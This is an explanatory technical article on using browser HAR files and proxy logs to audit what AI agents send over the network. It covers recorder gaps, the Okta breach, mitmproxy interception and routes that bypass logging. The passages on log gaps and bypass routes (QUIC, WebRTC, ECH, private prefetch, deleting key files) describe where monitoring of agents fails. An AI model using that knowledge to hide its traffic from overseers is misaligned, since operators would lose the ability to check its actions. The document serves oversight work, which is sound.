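A log of the browser's traffic would show that the browser fetched recipe 319 before anyone opened it, and might show whether the phone number left the insurance form. Browsers and automation tools usually save such a log as an HTTP Archive (HAR), a JSON file that lists requests and responses with their headers, contents and times. A HAR made inside the browser contains readable text even from encrypted connections, but it can lack a large part of a session, and the file may contain no sign of the gap.

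### One entry, field by field

*HTTP Archive Specification* (Souders, 2009) traces the format to Firebug, a Firefox add-on for web developers, whose programmers needed a way to export network data. Souders suggested that they agree on a common format with HttpWatch, another traffic viewer, instead of inventing their own. The W3C working group on web performance drafted a standard but never published it, and the draft now carries the notice "DO NOT USE". Many tools still write version 1.2 of the format.

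Suppose an agent types "Less salt next time" into the notes for recipe 318, and the page autosaves the text. With some fields left out, the HAR entry might look like this:

```
{
  "startedDateTime": "2026-12-01T14:03:07.412Z",
  "time": 86,
  "request": {
    "method": "POST",
    "url": "https://recipes.example/drafts/318",
    "headers": [
      {"name": "Content-Type", "value": "text/plain;charset=UTF-8"}
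    ],
    "postData": {
      "mimeType": "text/plain;charset=UTF-8",
      "text": "Less salt next time"
    }
  },
  "response": {
    "status": 204,
    "headers": [],
    "content": {"size": 0, "mimeType": ""}
  },
  "timings": {
    "blocked": 2, "dns": -1, "connect": -1,
    "send": 1, "wait": 81, "receive": 2
  },
  "_initiator": {"type": "script"}
}
```

The first two lines give when the request started and its total duration, 86 milliseconds. The "request" part contains the method, the address, the headers and, under "postData", the payload, which here is the whole text of the notes field. The server replied with 204, a code for success with nothing to send back. The browser spent 81 of the 86 milliseconds waiting for that reply. The two values of -1 mark steps that did not apply, because the browser already had an open connection and didn't need to find the server or connect to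 it.

The last field shows what caused the request, in this case a script. Chrome adds this field to the standard ones. HAR 1.2 allows such additions if their names start with an underscore, as Dick explains in the documentation for a programming library for HAR files.

A reviewer can compare the start time with the agent's action log if the two clocks agree. The recipe page saves notes after two seconds without typing, so the agent's last typing action should have ended at about 14:03:05.

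### Why the text is readable

HTTPS encrypts traffic with TLS so that nobody between the browser and the server can read it. The owner of the Wi-Fi router can see that the two are exchanging data, but can't read the notes about salt. The browser encrypts the page's payload just before sending it, and decrypts the response before the page reads it. A recorder inside the browser copies the data while it is in plain text, so it doesn't have to interfere with the encryption.

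Most recorders for Chrome and Edge rely on the DevTools Protocol, an interface through which outside programs control Chromium browsers and read their network events. In Chromium's definition of the protocol, the first event for a request comes when the page is "about to send" it, so the browser may still block the request or the connection may fail. Later events report a response or a failure. An entry without a response therefore shows that the page tried to send something, but not that any server received it.

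### Ways to make the log

The simplest method is to export a HAR by hand from the browser's developer tools. Duende Software's *Export HAR Files for Analyzing Client-Side Interactions* tells users to open the tools and tick "Preserve log" first, then visit the page and repeat the steps that cause the problem. Otherwise, Chrome clears the list of requests whenever the tab opens a new page. This method suits a person reproducing a fault but is less useful for an unattended agent, because somebody has to prepare the browser before the run and export the file before closing the browser.

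An operator can instead connect a program to the DevTools Protocol, which gives the most detail in Chromium browsers. For many requests, the protocol reports which cookies the browser sent, which ones it held back, and why. For example, it can show that the user's privacy settings blocked a tracking cookie. The program has to turn on network events for each tab or worker it follows, and request response bodies separately.

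The automation tool Playwright writes a HAR directly. Its *Release notes* list functions, added in version 1.60, that start and stop HAR recording partway through a session. Version 1.59 had already added annotated videos that agents can offer as "receipts" for their work, so an operator can make both kinds of record with the same tool. But Playwright writes the HAR only when the program stops the recording or closes the browser session properly. If the machine running the browser crashes, or the operator destroys it before then, there may be no HAR.

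WebDriver BiDi is a newer protocol that several browser makers are developing so that one program can control different browsers. W3C's *WebDriver BiDi* (2026), still a working draft, lets a recorder subscribe to events from the whole browser or only from certain tabs. Getting the contents of requests and responses takes an extra command, which browsers have started supporting at different times. Firefox made request payloads available in version 146, according to the developer jdescottes in *Add support for dataType "request" to addDataCollector, getData and disownData*. A request to add the feature to WebKit, Safari's engine, was opened only in late November 2025 (Moura (2025), in *[WebDriver][BiDi] Implement the network.addDataCollector command*). An operator who wants payloads from several browsers should test each one first.

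A browser extension can also record traffic. This is convenient in a browser that a person already uses, but the extension may start too late to record the first page's requests.

### Network records from agent services

Some companies that rent out browsers for agents now store network data alongside the session replay. One example is Cloudflare's Browser Run. According to Cloudflare's *Session recording*, the replay is a list of page changes and mouse and keyboard events, not a video, and a player uses it to rebuild what was on the screen. For each tab, customers can also retrieve the requests with the available headers, payloads, status codes, timings and sizes, or download them as a HAR file.

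The network record can expose data that the replay hides. Cloudflare masks the contents of all input fields in the replay by default, so in the insurance example a reviewer would see the agent fill in the form but could not read the email address. If a script sent that address to another company, the network record might contain it in a payload. Someone who shares the recording because the replay looks harmless could therefore disclose the address.

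The replay also leaves out frames from other origins, which often contain consent banners, as Sakib and colleagues note. A reviewer might then find new advertising scripts in the network record but no banner in the replay to explain them.

A customer has to turn on Cloudflare's recording when the session starts and can't add it after reconnecting. Recordings last at most two hours, and Cloudflare deletes them after 30 days.

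Amazon offers a similar record in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Session Recording and Replay*, the recording includes page changes, clicks, scrolls, form entries, console messages, DevTools Protocol events and network events. The replay console shows requests and responses with their status codes and times. Amazon stores the data in the customer's own storage account, so the customer decides how long to keep it. It uploads the data in batches during the session, which should save the earlier part if the browser crashes.

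Both services keep much more evidence of background requests than the screenshots and videos from Microsoft and Warp provide. But recording is optional in both, so a session that ran there may have no network record.

### Traffic before the recorder starts

A recorder that uses the DevTools Protocol receives network events only after it turns them on. It misses any requests the page sent earlier, unless it can reload the page so that the page sends similar ones.

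This problem spoiled much of the data in Sakib and colleagues' study of agents and trackers. SuperScraper, the agent that worked from screenshots, used an ordinary Chrome browser with an extension that captured responses. The extension captured no responses on 1,684 of the 1,988 first pages the agent visited (84.7%), compared with 0.9% of later pages.

A separate part of the recorder logged JavaScript activity on 93% of the first pages with missing responses, so those pages had been active. The researchers traced the fault to the extension's timing. It had to start and attach itself to Chrome's debugging interface before the first page began to load. SuperScraper restarted Chrome for every site, so it ran into the problem on every first page. When the researchers launched the same browser and extension through Playwright, the share of first pages without responses fell to 2%.

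Even the 304 first pages with some captured responses were mostly useless, because the median time between the start of the visit and the last recorded event was zero seconds. Including those pages would have reduced SuperScraper's lead over the ordinary Chromium crawler from 2.42 tracker organisations per page to 0.84. A reviewer of such a log would see some network data and might assume it was complete.

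The same fault was milder in the browsers of the 26 human participants. Their browsers were already running when they used the extension, but it still missed the responses on 24% of first pages and 7% of later ones. The recorder for Browser-use, the other agent, used the DevTools Protocol directly and had no responses for 5% of all pages. Some of those pages may have failed to load, since the study kept only successful responses.

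Sakib and colleagues recommend capturing traffic through the browser's protocol and checking that the log of the first page is complete. The first page matters particularly in agent sessions because the cookie banner often appears there. If the recorder starts a few seconds late, the log may omit trackers that loaded before the agent made a choice, so a reviewer can't tell whether the site waited for consent.

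A more reliable recorder can also change what websites do. On 875 pages that SuperScraper visited with both launch methods, scripts requested the name of the computer's graphics hardware on 1.3% of pages after a normal launch and 44.8% after a launch through Playwright. The researchers suspect that bot-detection scripts detected signs of automation and ran extra checks. The two runs also differed in whether the agent imitated human behaviour, so the launch method may not explain the whole difference. Still, a session recorded through Playwright may contain requests that the site would not have triggered in the user's own browser.

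An operator can test for a late start by having the agent's browser open a small page that sends a known request, both before and after the task. If either request is missing from the log, the recorder wasn't working at that point. Finding both doesn't prove that the log is complete, but without such a test, an empty log is not evidence that a page sent nothing.

### Tabs, frames and workers

A recorder that runs for the whole session can still miss part of the browser's traffic, because a link may open in a new tab or a page may contain frames that Chromium runs in separate processes. To log clicks and script requests, Sakib and colleagues had to use a feature that automatically attaches the recorder to frames from other origins. Cloudflare keeps a separate network record for each tab, so a reviewer who downloads only one record can miss what the agent did in another tab.

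Some recorders can be set to leave out traffic. Playwright, for example, can limit a HAR to addresses that match a pattern, such as those on the insurer's own domain. This keeps the file small but omits every request to an advertising company on another domain. Before drawing conclusions from a missing request, a reviewer needs to know whether the operator set such a filter.

Service workers are easy to miss because they run outside any page. Playwright has reported their requests by default since version 1.57, but only in Chromium browsers. Pecoraro (2019) found in *ServiceWorker Inspector* that Safari's developer tools did not list the requests from Twitter's service worker, although the browser's timing data showed that the files had loaded. The tools did list such requests for a small demonstration site. The bug report was still open in November 2025.

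In the earlier example of the cancelled order, a service worker retries the message after the agent has closed the chat tab. A recorder that records only that tab's requests would miss the retry even if it kept running for another half hour.

### One fetch, two events

A recorder that covers service workers may list the same fetch twice. In an example from Playwright's documentation, a page fetches data.json through a worker that passes on every request from the page. Playwright reports one request event that belongs to the page and another that belongs to the worker.

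The page's request stopped at the worker, which then made its own request, so only the worker's request could have reached the network. If the file had been a report containing the user's email address, a reviewer who counted both events would wrongly conclude that the browser sent the address twice.

Playwright marks which requests came from a worker and which of the page's responses a worker supplied. If the recorder covered both the page and the worker, the combinations usually mean the following:

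| Events for one address | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| One from the page and one from the worker | The worker passed the request on, and at most one copy left the browser |
| One from the page, answered by the worker | The worker used a stored copy, and nothing left the browser |
| One from the worker alone | The worker sent something by itself, such as a delayed message |

In the second case, a log that missed the worker's traffic would look the same. The DevTools Protocol can help because it can report whether the data in a service worker's response came from the worker's storage, the browser's cache or the network.

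Similar labels exist for responses from the ordinary disk cache and from the store of prefetched pages. A reviewer counting the requests that left the computer should check for these labels first. Not every tool copies them into its HAR files.

### Requests sent as a page closes

Beacons and keepalive requests can outlive the page that sent them. If the recorder follows only that page, it may log the request but not the response, even though the server may well have received the data. Chrome's developer tools, for example, can show a keepalive request with the status "(unknown)" because the page was gone before the reply came.

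Developer tools can also list a request that never reaches the server. *Beacons not sent with active Service Worker*, a post on Samsung's developer forum, describes beacons that the tools showed as pending but that never arrived. This happened only on pages with an active service worker, and the beacons arrived normally when the developer bypassed it. The post is a single report and may concern a bug that no longer exists, but it is a good reason not to treat a pending entry as proof of delivery.

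The operator should therefore keep the recorder attached to the browser for a while after the agent closes its last tab. If a beacon still has no response in the log, the operator could confirm that it arrived only by checking the receiving company's server logs.

### Missing payloads and responses

A log can list a request without its payload. In the DevTools Protocol, the event for a new request may omit the payload if it is too long, though a separate field still shows that there was one. The recorder can then fetch the payload, but the result leaves out files uploaded in a form. If an agent attached the wrong bank statement to an insurance claim, the log would probably show the upload and its time but not the document's contents.

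*The Sad State of HAR* (ericlaw, 2015) also pointed out that the format had no set way to store binary payloads. Some tracking scripts compress text before sending it, which turns it into binary data. Depending on the tool, the payload may be missing from the HAR or too damaged to decompress, and a search for the user's email address would then find nothing.

Chromium may also lose the contents of responses when the tab moves to another site, because by default it keeps them with the process that displays the page. An experimental option preserves them, as does a recorder that retrieves each response as soon as it finishes. All browsers have limited memory, and the WebDriver BiDi draft defines a specific error for data that the browser "already evicted".

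Firefox has its own gaps. It could not collect the content of responses from its memory cache, according to jdescottes in *Support data scheme for network.getData*. When a server redirects the browser to another address, both requests share one ID, and Firefox doesn't try to collect the body of the first response, according to a Mozilla bug report. These gaps rarely matter if the reviewer wants to know what the browser sent, but they matter more if the question is what information the page gave the agent, such as whether the server's reply contained an error message that the page never displayed.

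### WebSocket messages

Some pages open a WebSocket, a lasting connection that lets the page and the server exchange messages without a new HTTP request for each one. Chat programs and shared documents often use one. If the recipe site autosaved notes over a WebSocket, the browser would send one request to open the connection, then send the text in messages.

The HAR format doesn't specify how to store WebSocket messages, as ericlaw also complained. Chrome's developer tools put them in an extra field whose name begins with an underscore. Playwright's HAR files lacked WebSocket traffic until 2026, when version 1.61 added "WebSocket requests" to them. It is unclear from that wording whether a file contains the text of every message, so an operator should send a test message to check. With an older version, an agent could have typed a whole document without any of the text appearing in the HAR.

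The DevTools Protocol reports each WebSocket message with its contents, so a recorder that uses the protocol directly can save the messages. For WebTransport, a newer technology with a similar purpose, the protocol reports when the page creates, establishes and closes a connection, but not the data sent over it.

### Placeholder values

Some numbers in HAR files are not measurements. A size or time of -1 means that the tool had no value or that the field didn't apply. Chrome records a status of 0, which is not a real HTTP code, for a request that got no response. Playwright's "minimal" mode omits timings, sizes and cookies, so an empty cookie list in such a file doesn't mean that the browser sent no cookies.

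Logged headers may also be incomplete. In Chromium, the complete headers arrive in a second event, and according to the protocol's definition, not every request has one. Cobalt, a Google browser for televisions and similar devices, keeps an older copy of the code that writes HAR files in Chrome's developer tools. A comment at the top of that copy says that some fields are not yet supported. Before taking an empty field to mean that the data was absent, a reviewer can check how the same tool fills in that field for a request whose contents are known.

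### The Okta breach

A HAR is dangerous to store because the details that make it useful include session tokens. When someone logs in to a website, the server usually gives the browser a session token, often in a cookie, and the browser sends it back with each later request. Anyone who copies the token can often use the account without the password. When an agent works in a user's accounts, the log contains many of these tokens.

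Support staff at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, routinely asked customers for HAR files to help with troubleshooting (Bradbury, 2023, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*). Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to the support system and to files from 134 customers. Some were HAR files containing valid session tokens, which the intruder used to take over sessions belonging to five customers.

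The intruder logged in with the password to a service account, which is meant for software. An Okta employee had saved the password in a personal Google account on a work laptop, and Okta thinks someone probably broke into that Google account or a personal device. In November, Okta said the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users (Krebs on Security, 2023).

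Okta's investigators missed an intruder's file downloads for two weeks because they searched for the wrong type of log event. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, explains that opening a file from a support case produced one type of event, while opening it from the system's "Files" tab produced another. The investigators searched the events linked to support cases, but the intruder had used the tab. Okta found the downloads only after BeyondTrust, one of the affected customers, supplied a suspicious IP address.

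Okta cancelled the tokens it found in the stolen files. It also introduced an option that makes administrators log in again when their network changes, so a copied token is harder to use elsewhere. Auth0's *Sanitizing HTTP Traces* describes a program that tries to remove passwords, cookies and other secrets from HAR files when customers upload them to Okta's support cases.

### What a sanitised export removes

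Chrome's developer tools now remove some secrets from exported logs by default. According to Chromium's *[network] Export sanitized HARs by default*, an exported file omits the Cookie, Set-Cookie and Authorization headers unless the user turns on a setting that allows sensitive data. Cookie and Set-Cookie carry cookies to and from the server, and Authorization carries login credentials. Chromium browsers have worked this way since version 130, according to Posit's *What is a HAR file?*.

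A sanitised HAR keeps payloads and URLs, so it could still show if a script on the insurance page sent the email address to an advertising company. It no longer shows whether the request carried a cookie that linked it to an earlier visit, whether the company set a new identifying cookie in its reply, or which of two accounts the agent was using. Posit, which makes data analysis software, says its engineers need the missing headers to solve most support cases and asks customers to turn the setting on.

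A sanitised file can still be unsafe to share, because sanitising removes three headers but leaves credentials elsewhere in the requests. Authelia's *HTTP Archive Files*, written for users of a login program, warns that usernames and passwords appear in the data sent to one address and that a token appears in the address of another request. The export menu sanitises by default, but tests in Chromium's code show that the function behind it keeps cookies and authorization headers unless the calling program tells it otherwise, so a HAR from another tool may contain those headers too.

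An operator who needs evidence about identity could replace each cookie value with a label before storing the log, using the same label for every occurrence of a value. A reviewer could then see that two requests carried the same identifier, but nobody could use the label to log in. The operator can also log the agent out of each website as soon as the task ends. If the site cancels the token at logout, a thief who later finds the log can't use it to enter the account, but may still be able to read everything the agent typed.

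## Proxy logs and what encryption hides from them

A recorder inside the browser can start too late, miss a service worker's requests or stop when a tab closes. A proxy is less prone to these faults because it is a separate server that receives the browser's traffic and passes it on to the internet. Most of that traffic is encrypted, and unless the operator gives the proxy a way to decrypt it, the proxy can log little more about it than server names, times and some byte counts.

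### A proxy that does not decrypt

For a page without encryption, the browser sends the proxy a GET with the full address, and the proxy can log all of it. For an HTTPS page, the browser first asks for a tunnel:

```
CONNECT recipes.example:443 HTTP/1.1
```

The proxy connects to port 443 on that host, the usual port for HTTPS, and tells the browser that the tunnel is open. According to the documentation for mitmproxy, a free program for inspecting web traffic, a conventional proxy then "blindly forwards data in both directions". The browser and the website set up TLS through the tunnel, so the path, headers and payload of every request are encrypted when they reach the proxy.

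The proxy receives the host name because it needs the name to find the server. Chromium's *Proxy support in Chrome* explains that Chrome leaves the DNS lookup to an HTTP proxy and sends the proxy the host name unencrypted.

### The autosave request in a tunnel log

In the invented HAR entry, the recipe page sent the note "Less salt next time" in a POST at 14:03:07. Suppose the browser's traffic also went through Squid, a widely used proxy. Squid's log might contain this line:

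```
1796134060.518 330142 10.0.0.5 TCP_TUNNEL/200 48213 CONNECT recipes.example:443 - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.20 -
```

Squid's *Customizable Log Formats* gives the meaning of each value:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1796134060.518 | When Squid wrote the line, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 14:07:40) |
| 330142 | How long the tunnel lasted, in milliseconds |
| 10.0.0.5 | The IP address of the agent's machine |
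| TCP_TUNNEL/200 | Squid opened the tunnel |
| 48213 | Bytes delivered to the browser |
| CONNECT recipes.example:443 | The request for a tunnel, with the host and port |
| HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.20 | The IP address of the website's server |

The two dashes stand for a user name and a content type, which Squid doesn't have here. The line doesn't include the POST method, the path "/drafts/318" or the note. The 200 means that Squid opened the tunnel. The recipe site's own status code, 204, passed through encrypted.

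The byte count in Squid's default log format includes only data sent to the browser, in this case mostly the recipe page and its pictures, so it doesn't show how much the browser sent. An operator can add a field for request size, but should upload a test file to check that the field includes data sent through a tunnel. Even a count of outgoing bytes would reveal little here, because the note's 19 characters go through the same tunnel as the headers and cookies of every other request to the site.

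The timing is just as coarse. Squid normally writes a line when a transaction ends, so the reviewer has to subtract the duration to find when it began. The tunnel opened at 14:02:10, when the agent loaded the page, and closed at 14:07:40. The browser sent the 14:03:07 autosave over the same connection, so the log has no separate entry for it. Someone who copied the log at 14:05 would find no line for the recipe site.

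Real log lines look much the same. *Squid access.log* (Kornexl, 2020), a mailing list post, includes a log in which one tunnel to 3c.web.de lasted 8.8 seconds and delivered 47,056 bytes. The entry does not show how many requests the browser made.

A tunnel log is more useful when the hidden request goes to another company. If a script on the insurance form sends a hash of the email address to tracker.example, the log should contain a line for that host. The line is good evidence that the browser contacted the company, but not that it sent the hash, because the same script might have reported only an ordinary page view. The line could also come from a preconnect, in which the browser opens a connection without sending a request. A very small byte count would be consistent with either a preconnect or a beacon that received an empty reply.

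Some operators redirect traffic to the proxy at the network level instead of changing the browser's settings. The browser then sends no CONNECT request, and the log may contain only IP addresses. One Squid user had log entries for 157.240.16.63 and 172.217.163.132 and asked how to get host names. In *access log without hostname*, Alex suggested that Squid read the unencrypted start of each TLS connection, which usually includes the host name.

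Some agent software keeps a similar log. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to audit what an AI coding agent* describes OpenShell, a sandbox that logs each attempt to connect to an outside server. Each entry records the host, the port, the program that made the attempt and whether the sandbox allowed it. NVIDIA calls this a "complete map" of the services the agent tried to reach. For an agent with a browser, the log would also include every advertising company that a page contacted, and it would list these under the browser's name, as it would the sites the agent chose to visit.

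### How an intercepting proxy reads HTTPS

To read the note itself, the proxy has to end the browser's encrypted connection and open another to the website. TLS is designed to prevent this. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file that ties its name to an encryption key. An organisation called a certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate. Browsers accept certificates only from CAs on a list, so they normally refuse one that a proxy has made for itself.

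mitmproxy gets round this with a CA of its own. According to mitmproxy's *About Certificates*, the program creates the CA's keys the first time it runs, and they are different for every installation. The operator then installs the CA's certificate on the agent's machine, which makes the browser accept any certificate that this copy of mitmproxy signs. When the agent opens the recipe site, the mitmproxy documentation gives these steps:

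1. The browser connects to mitmproxy and asks for a tunnel to recipes.example.
2. mitmproxy replies that the tunnel is open, although it has not opened one.
3. The browser starts a TLS connection and gives the host name in its opening message.
4. mitmproxy pauses that connection and makes its own TLS connection to the real server, using the same name.
5. The server returns its certificate, which lists the names it is valid for.
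6. mitmproxy makes a new certificate with those names, signs it with its own CA and completes the connection to the browser.
7. The browser sends its request to mitmproxy, which decrypts it.
8. mitmproxy encrypts the request again and sends it to the server.

Replies come back the same way. mitmproxy holds everything in readable form between the two TLS connections, so its log can contain the POST to /drafts/318, the headers, the text "Less salt next time" and the 204 reply. It can also time the request separately from the tunnel.

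mitmproxy contacts the real server before it answers the browser because it needs the right names for the certificate. One IP address can host many websites, and the name in the browser's opening message determines which certificate the server returns. This becomes a problem when the browser encrypts that message.

### Saving the keys and decrypting later

An operator can also read the encrypted contents without placing anything between the browser and the website. The browser and the server agree on secret keys at the start of each TLS connection. Wireshark's *Transport Layer Security (TLS)* explains that Firefox, Chrome and some other programs can write these secrets to a file. Another program records the encrypted packets entering and leaving the machine. A reviewer later loads the secrets and the recorded packets into Wireshark, a network traffic analyser, which decrypts the packets.

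*The SSLKEYLOGFILE Format for TLS* (Thomson, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes a file in which each line has a label for the type of secret, a random value that identifies the connection, and the secret itself. The format also works for QUIC and other newer protocols that cause trouble for intercepting proxies.

This method interferes less with the session. The browser connects to the real server and checks its real certificate, so the operator doesn't need to install a CA, and the website can't reject the connection for having been altered. The operator can also give the packets to one person and the keys to another, so that neither can read the session alone. Wireshark (2024) can embed the keys in the packet file, because people find it awkward to keep the two together, but doing so removes this protection.

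Decrypting a packet capture with logged keys is also more likely to leave an operator with no readable traffic. Decryption may require the connection's opening messages, so a capture that starts late can leave the rest unreadable. The method works only for programs that can log their keys. The browser also writes the key file on the agent's own machine, where an agent with file system access might delete it. An operator who already runs mitmproxy can have the proxy log the keys for both of its connections instead, according to mitmproxy's *Wireshark and SSL/TLS Master Secrets*.

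Thomson and colleagues intend the format for systems that handle only test data and say that it "MUST NOT be used in a production system". Anyone who gets the keys can decrypt recorded traffic and alter a connection that is still open. The method therefore suits a trial run with dummy accounts much better than an agent working in a user's real email.

### Traffic that bypasses the proxy

A proxy can log only the traffic that reaches it. A request that takes another route leaves no entry, not even a host name, so the log looks the same as if the request had never been made.

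The simplest cause is a program that ignores the proxy settings. mitmproxy's *Proxy Modes* gives Android apps as a common example, and recommends capturing traffic through the operating system or a virtual private network instead. mitmproxy's local mode captures traffic from every program on the machine, or only from one that the operator names. On Linux, this mode misses traffic from containers, a common type of sandbox, unless they share the machine's own network connection. An operator who runs an agent in a container could easily overlook the missing traffic, because the proxy would still log traffic from other programs on the machine.

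Even when a proxy is configured, Chrome connects directly to "localhost", the machine it runs on, unless the operator overrides this with a special rule. By default, then, if an agent tests a website that runs on its own machine, the proxy log will contain none of the requests to that site. The Chromium project considers the exception a security measure, because browsers give localhost extra privileges.

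A backup setting can leave a larger gap in the proxy log. An operator can set Chrome to use a proxy but connect directly if the proxy is unreachable. If the proxy fails briefly, Chrome marks it as bad and tries the direct connection first for the next five minutes. The agent keeps working during that time, but the log is empty. Without the backup, Chrome's requests would fail, which is inconvenient but leaves no unlogged traffic.

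HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, can also get past a proxy. It runs over QUIC, which sends data by UDP, while older versions use TCP. These are two basic ways of carrying data across the internet, and many proxies handle only TCP. When Chrome is set to use an ordinary HTTP proxy, it sends HTTPS requests through a TCP tunnel, so the problem should not arise. It is more likely when an operator redirects TCP traffic at the network level and forgets UDP. Proxymate's *mitm browser trust*, the documentation of a small proxy project, warns that macOS system proxy settings also cover only TCP.

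mitmproxy has been able to intercept HTTP/3 in its main capture modes since version 11, which Jain and Hils (2024), in *Mitmproxy 11*, announced. But browsers now resist it. According to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in November 2025, Chrome accepts a locally installed CA for connections over TCP but not over QUIC. Jain and Hils wrote that Firefox had no such restriction. That is out of date, since Mozilla's *Make network.http.http3.disable_when_third_party_roots_found configurable via enterprise policy* describes a newer Firefox setting that ends an HTTP/3 attempt when the certificate comes from an added CA.

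Chrome's refusal to accept mitmproxy's certificate over QUIC can help the reviewer, because Chrome then falls back to HTTP/2 over TCP, where it accepts the certificate and mitmproxy can read the request. An operator whose proxy handles only TCP can cause the same fallback by blocking UDP on port 443. However, Pardue pointed out on a mailing list that customers of Cloudflare's inspection service, which supports HTTP/3, leave UDP open.

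Proxy logs can miss data sent over WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in web pages. Pages can also use WebRTC to send text and files, usually over UDP and sometimes directly to another person's computer. An HTTP proxy doesn't carry this traffic, and according to Chromium, Chrome can't send UDP through a SOCKS proxy either. Chrome's policy value "disable_non_proxied_udp" stops WebRTC from using UDP outside a proxy.

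Capturing the UDP packets would not be enough to read them. In WebRTC, each browser checks the other side's certificate against a fingerprint that the page supplies, not against a list of CAs, so installing mitmproxy's CA has no effect. The two sides usually exchange these fingerprints through the website's server, so an intercepting proxy may log the messages that set up the connection. A reviewer could learn from those messages that the page opened a channel whose contents are missing from the log.

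The strongest remedy for all of these gaps is a firewall that blocks every route to the internet except the proxy, so that traffic that would have bypassed the log fails instead. This can break video calls and badly written programs, but an operator can find out about those failures and would have no warning of traffic missing from the log.

### Traffic that passes through unread

Other traffic reaches the proxy, but the proxy can't read it. The log then shows at least that a connection took place, and sometimes which server it went to.

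Some applications use certificate pinning, which means they accept only a particular certificate or key for their own servers. They reject mitmproxy's certificates even after the operator installs its CA. mitmproxy's documentation recommends exempting the affected hosts from interception if the contents of their traffic don't matter, and otherwise altering the application. The exemption lets the application work again, but mitmproxy then forwards traffic to those hosts without decrypting it, as an ordinary proxy would. Pinning is mostly used in phone apps and other separate programs, so it seldom affects what a website sends from a desktop browser.

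Encrypted DNS hides lookups from operators who use a DNS log as an easy record of the sites a machine contacted. With DNS over HTTPS, for example, the lookups travel inside an HTTPS connection, so the log shows only a connection to the DNS provider. This hardly matters with an ordinary HTTP proxy, because Chrome gives the proxy each host name and leaves the lookup to it. It matters more when an operator redirects traffic at the network level, because the browser then does its own lookups.

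In that set-up, the proxy can usually still find the host name in the opening message of each TLS connection, as in Alex's advice on Squid. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), a new standard, lets the browser encrypt that message with a key that the website publishes through DNS. Someone watching the network then sees a public name that many sites can share, such as their hosting company's name, instead of the site's host name. The IP address is still visible, but it doesn't identify the site if thousands of sites use it.

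Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) does not hide the host from a proxy that receives CONNECT requests, because those requests name the host. But ECH is an obstacle for a proxy that intercepts redirected traffic, because the proxy needs the name to make a matching certificate. Jain and Hils solved this by having mitmproxy delete the ECH keys from DNS answers, so the browser has to send the name unencrypted. This works only on DNS answers that mitmproxy can read and alter, so an operator may also have to turn off encrypted DNS.

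Browser makers let administrators turn ECH off:

- In Chrome, ECH is available by default, but whether Chrome uses it depends on the server, the DNS record and the stage of Google's rollout, according to Tenable's *2.22 Ensure 'Enable TLS Encrypted ClientHello' Is Enabled*.
- Edge has the same conditions. Microsoft calls its policy for disabling ECH a temporary measure that it will replace.
- Mozilla's *DisableEncryptedClientHello* describes a policy available since Firefox 127. Firefox continues to send the ECH field with the policy on, but doesn't use it.

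An ECH field in a packet capture is not, by itself, evidence that the browser hid a host name. Rescorla and colleagues allow browsers without a key to send a dummy field so that real ones don't stand out.

Private prefetches hide even more. When Google Search or another participating site requests it, Chrome can fetch linked pages through a Google proxy to hide the user's IP address from the linked site. Google's *Private prefetch proxy in Chrome for network administrators* acknowledges that this moves the connection out of the administrator's view. Chrome makes no observable DNS lookup for the linked site, and the network carries only an encrypted connection to Google's proxy. If the agent then clicks the link, Chrome can show the page from its local copy, again without a lookup. The video would then show the agent reading a page from a site that doesn't appear in the network log.

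Administrators can restore part of the record by having their DNS server reply that a test address, dns-tunnel-check.googlezip.net, doesn't exist. Chrome looks up this address when it starts and when the network changes. If it gets that reply, it looks up the linked site whenever the user opens a prefetched page. These lookups record prefetched pages that the agent opened, but not those that Chrome fetched and never showed.

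An operator who sets a proxy in Chrome's own settings probably won't encounter private prefetches. According to a comment in *prefetch proxy configurator*, a file in Chromium's source code, Chrome disables the feature when the user has set a proxy. The log then misses no private prefetches, but only because the proxy stopped Chrome from making them. The same search could trigger them in the user's everyday browser, without the proxy.

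### Text that the page encrypts itself

An intercepting proxy removes only the encryption that the browser adds. If a script on the insurance form encrypts the email address with an advertising company's public key, mitmproxy's log, a HAR and a packet capture decrypted with a TLS key file will all contain the same unreadable payload.

The log normally also contains the script itself, because the browser downloaded it through the proxy, and a programmer may be able to find the line that reads the email field. That line is good evidence of what the script was written to collect, but weaker evidence of what this payload contained, especially if the script collects several fields or encrypts other data with the same key.

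In an end-to-end encrypted chat, the recording can supply the message text missing from the proxy log, since the text appears on the agent's screen. The log can show when each encrypted message was sent, though matching messages to payloads involves some guesswork if the agent sent several close together.

### Advantages over a log made in the browser

An in-browser log covers only the browser. If an agent with terminal access uploaded a file with the command-line tool curl, the HAR would not record it. A proxy that captures the whole machine's traffic would log the upload. If the proxy intercepts traffic and curl accepts the proxy's CA, the log would also contain the file.

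The operator can start the proxy before the browser, which avoids the late start that made Sakib and colleagues lose most of their data on first pages. The proxy also keeps logging after a tab closes, so the log would include the service worker's late message about the cancelled order, as long as the laptop was still sending its traffic through the proxy.

A proxy log also avoids the double entries that service workers can cause in a browser log. The proxy receives only what leaves the browser, so it logs one request if the worker passes the fetch on and none if the worker serves a stored copy. But this means the log omits everything the page loaded from storage, so a reviewer can't use it to list all the files the page used.

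An operator can also run the proxy on a separate machine, so that an agent that deletes files or crashes its own computer can't damage the existing log entries. NVIDIA stores OpenShell's logs in the gateway for later review. Running mitmproxy on the agent's own machine gives much less protection, because an agent with enough privileges could stop the program or edit its files.

Operators can use even a log of tunnels to check a HAR, without decrypting anything. If the proxy lists a tunnel to tracker.example and the HAR has no request to that host, the browser may only have opened a connection in advance, or the recorder may have missed a request. A large byte count makes a missed request much more likely.

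### What interception costs

Installing mitmproxy's CA weakens the machine's security because the browser will then accept a certificate for any website, including the user's bank, if that CA signed it. Someone who steals the CA's private key and can intercept the machine's traffic could impersonate any website. mitmproxy stores the key in the operator's home folder and provides a separate certificate file, without the key, to copy to other devices. It is safer to run the proxy on another machine, give the agent's machine only the certificate, and remove the certificate after the session. While the proxy is in use, the browser can't check a website's real certificate and depends on the proxy to do so.

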